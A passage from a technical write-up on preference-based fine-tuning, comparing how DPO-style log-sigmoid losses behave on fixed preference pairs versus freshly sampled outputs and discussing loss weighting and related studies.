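At λ = 0.5, the step is three-quarters of a standard DPO step plus imitation of both outputs at a quarter of full strength. The imitation keeps the policy near the data, but half of it goes towards the dispreferred output.

### Fresh samples and fixed pairs

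The results differ partly because training on fresh samples limits which outputs can gain probability. Suppose training has reached a policy that gives three outputs probabilities of 0.04, 0.001 and 0.959, and the third output is wrong. If the model keeps training on its own new answers, it will produce that output about 96% of the time and be penalised each time. Training on a fixed dataset that compares only the first two outputs never corrects it.

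Suppression also fades on its own when answers are freshly sampled from the model. As a wrong answer's probability falls from 30% to 0.1%, it is sampled 300 times less often, and the average push against it shrinks by the same factor. In a fixed dataset, a dispreferred answer appears every epoch, however unlikely it has become, and only the sigmoid factor weakens the push.

Neither safeguard controls the direction of a single update, so right answers can still lose probability, as Deng and colleagues observed. The samples also have to be regenerated as the model changes. In the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, DPO reused answers the models had written before training, so compliant answers that gained probability during training did not lead to new comparisons. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* recommends an online version of DPO that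 generates new pairs after each round and uses the latest model as the new reference policy.

For log-sigmoid losses, this suggests a weight near 1 when each round uses new pairs from the current model, and a smaller weight as training continues on a fixed dataset. No experiment here tests that rule directly. The finding about nearly right answers should carry over more readily, because it depends on the same overlap between hidden embeddings that the CHES score measures.

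The weights used for right and wrong answers do not carry over to preference pairs. Giving right answers a weight of 0.1 and wrong ones a weight of 1 would correspond to λ = 10 in a pair, and DPO-Shift already produced unreadable text at λ = 1.05. The labels also differ, because an answer that a checker marks wrong usually is wrong, while a dispreferred answer may be good but second best, so suppressing it can remove something useful.

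A log-sigmoid loss barely changes the model once the margin on a preference pair is large, even if the model still makes the same error in different wording. Training that penalises fresh samples from the model continues to penalise the error until the model stops making it.
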